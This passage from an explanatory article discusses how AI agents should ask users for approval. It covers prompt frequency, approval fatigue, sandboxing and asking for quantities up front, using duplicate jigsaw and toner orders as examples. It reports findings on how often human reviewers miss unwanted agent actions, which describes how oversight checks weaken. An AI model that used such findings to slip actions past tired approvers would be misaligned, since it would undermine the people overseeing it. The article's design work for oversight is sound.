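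The group asked to approve every action did much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's figures imply that this group blocked about 60% of the unwanted actions. They saw only 18 prompts, about everyday matters such as emails and purchases, whereas Anthropic's testers judged commands in a coding agent. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference explains the gap.

### How often to ask

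No one has established how many prompts people can handle well. How often an agent should ask depends on how likely and how harmful a mistake would be, and on whether the person will still be paying attention. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often force users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they have little control over.

Confining an agent so that most mistakes do no lasting harm can reduce the number of approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that running Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, cut prompts by 84%. Sandboxing is less useful for repeated orders, because a payment has to leave the sandbox to have any effect.

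*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one. The best policy depended on how quickly the simulated user tired, a rate the researchers had to assume. They concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. In separate tests with simulated approvers, their designs averaged 0.75 prompts per harmless task. An overseer could get near that level by asking only about orders that exceed the declared total.

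### Asking for a number instead of a yes

A prompt at the moment of the repeat is easy to misunderstand. Suppose the agent asks "Order one map jigsaw for $25?", the user agrees, and the agent asks the same question two minutes later. If the user agrees again, the overseer can't tell whether they want two jigsaws or want only one and think their first answer did not register.

If the agent had asked at the start how many jigsaws the user wanted, the two users would have given different answers. They would also have been thinking about the gifts when they answered, not trying to clear a prompt. People can still answer a question about quantity by habit, particularly if a form already has "1" filled in, so it is better to leave the box empty.

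Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject a plan that has no mistakes because it could be better. Yan's rules did not include quantities, so that study does not test whether asking for a number works better either.

The difference in effort grows with the number of orders. Suppose an office wants 40 identical toner cartridges in a month, and the agent orders each one separately but accidentally repeats one order. If the manager has to approve every order, they will see 41 prompts, only one of which is for an accidental order. If they declare a total of 40 at the start, they will answer one question then and another when the agent tries to place the 41st order. The manager will stop the last order rather than the accidental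 one, but the office will still get 40 cartridges.

Sometimes users cannot give a number in advance. Someone buying chairs for a meeting may not know how many people are coming. They can set a temporary maximum or tell the agent to wait for the final guest list. The agent may also need to ask the user again if the shop cancels an order or sells out.

A later prompt should include what the user has already declared and what has happened since. For the twins, it might read: "You asked for two jigsaws. The shop has confirmed one, and another order timed out. Ordering again could leave you with three. Should the agent order another or wait?" The agent can't decide this from the original number, because the user didn't say whether they would mind a missing present more than a spare one.
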